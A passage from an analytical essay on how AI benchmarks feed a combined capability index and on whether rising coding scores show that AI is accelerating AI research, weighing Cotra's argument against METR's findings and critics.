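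A saturated benchmark does little harm to the index but also adds little to it. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a benchmark is sensitive only to abilities close to the difficulty of its questions. In the formula, a small gain in capability raises the score by *α* × *s* × (1 − *s*) times that gain. The increase at a score of 96% is less than a sixth of the increase at 50%, so the leading models' positions depend mainly on harder benchmarks.

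Faulty tests are a bigger problem because the formula assumes that a sufficiently capable model will score 100%. If unfair tests limit every honest solver to 84%, a very strong model will look weaker than it is.

Contamination has the opposite effect, but only if it helps some models more than others. If every model gained equally from known answers, the benchmark would look easier and the models' positions would hardly change. If the newest models gained most, as Cursor found with lookups on related benchmarks, the index would count some of that gain as ability. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that the index can overestimate models whose developers optimise for particular benchmarks. The risk is greatest for models with few results, and Epoch AI requires only four.

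Epoch AI still uses SWE-bench Verified in the index, although it labels the benchmark "Flawed" elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists it among 59 benchmarks in a fit that covers 264 models. Keeping it is defensible because the older scores still help place the models of 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI's own runs have no web access. One benchmark in 59 is also unlikely to move the overall trend much.

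Combining benchmarks into one index hides differences between kinds of skill. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than expected from its overall capability, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On a test of recognising places from images, Google's models did better than expected and several Claude models did worse. A company that concentrates on coding can therefore raise its models' index scores without improving them equally at everything else.

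### From coding scores to automated AI research

AI research consists largely of writing software and running experiments with it. Some people therefore argue that if models can do ever longer software tasks, they will soon do much of the research that produces better models, which will speed up progress. Cotra (2026) makes an unusually explicit version of this argument in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

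It starts from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, measured on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Each further step needs another assumption:

| Step | Size of the speed-up | Added assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Models are improving faster | 2 times | Equal steps on the index are equal gains in ability |
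| AI's help with research is the main cause | Most of the 2 times | METR's evidence, which Anthropic redacted, is sound |
| Research produces better algorithms faster | 2 to 3 times | Growth in training compute did not speed up |
| Researchers get more work done | 4 to 9 times | Labour and computing power for experiments matter equally |
| Researchers are faster still today | About 10 times | New ideas keep getting harder to find |
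| Progress accelerates further | Superintelligence within a year, on a naive extrapolation | Better models keep speeding up research by enough to offset this |

The fourth step has the largest effect on the result. Cotra assumes that research progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experimental computing power. If researchers make progress three times as fast with the same computing power, their effective labour must have grown ninefold.

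Squaring also magnifies any error in the starting figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's interval for the overall speed-up as about 1.3 to 3 times. Applying Cotra's steps to both ends gives a labour speed-up of about 2 to 25 times, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times, which fits the central estimate, but people are poor judges of their own productivity.

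The assumption of equal steps is also disputable. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units the way a thermometer does. If so, a finding that progress is "twice as fast" partly reflects the index used. In Fithian's result, for example, a tenfold increase in the time horizon takes much more improvement at some lengths than at others.

There are still good reasons to take the trend seriously. It has continued for years on different sets of tasks, and METR found similar growth in other fields, though the horizons there differed in length. Kwa and colleagues also found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them about as quickly. Forecasts based on the trend have tended to be too low. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a 24-hour horizon, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By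 November, the horizon was about a working week. The original METR paper forecast a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. Two more doublings at the current rate would reach it in mid-2027.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks with clear instructions and automatic grading, but research also requires choosing which problem to work on and judging whether an unexpected result matters. METR's November update included some work of this kind. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work.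 None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

These failures are evidence against the idea that a model with a working-week horizon can replace a researcher for a week. They are weaker evidence against the idea that models can speed up research, because a model that can't choose a good experiment can still save a researcher days of programming.

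SWE-bench Verified now provides very little evidence for either side, because fixing small, well-described bugs is only one part of research programming. METR's study of Anthropic addresses the question much more directly, because METR looked for acceleration inside a company that uses these models for research. But outsiders can't check the study's main conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.
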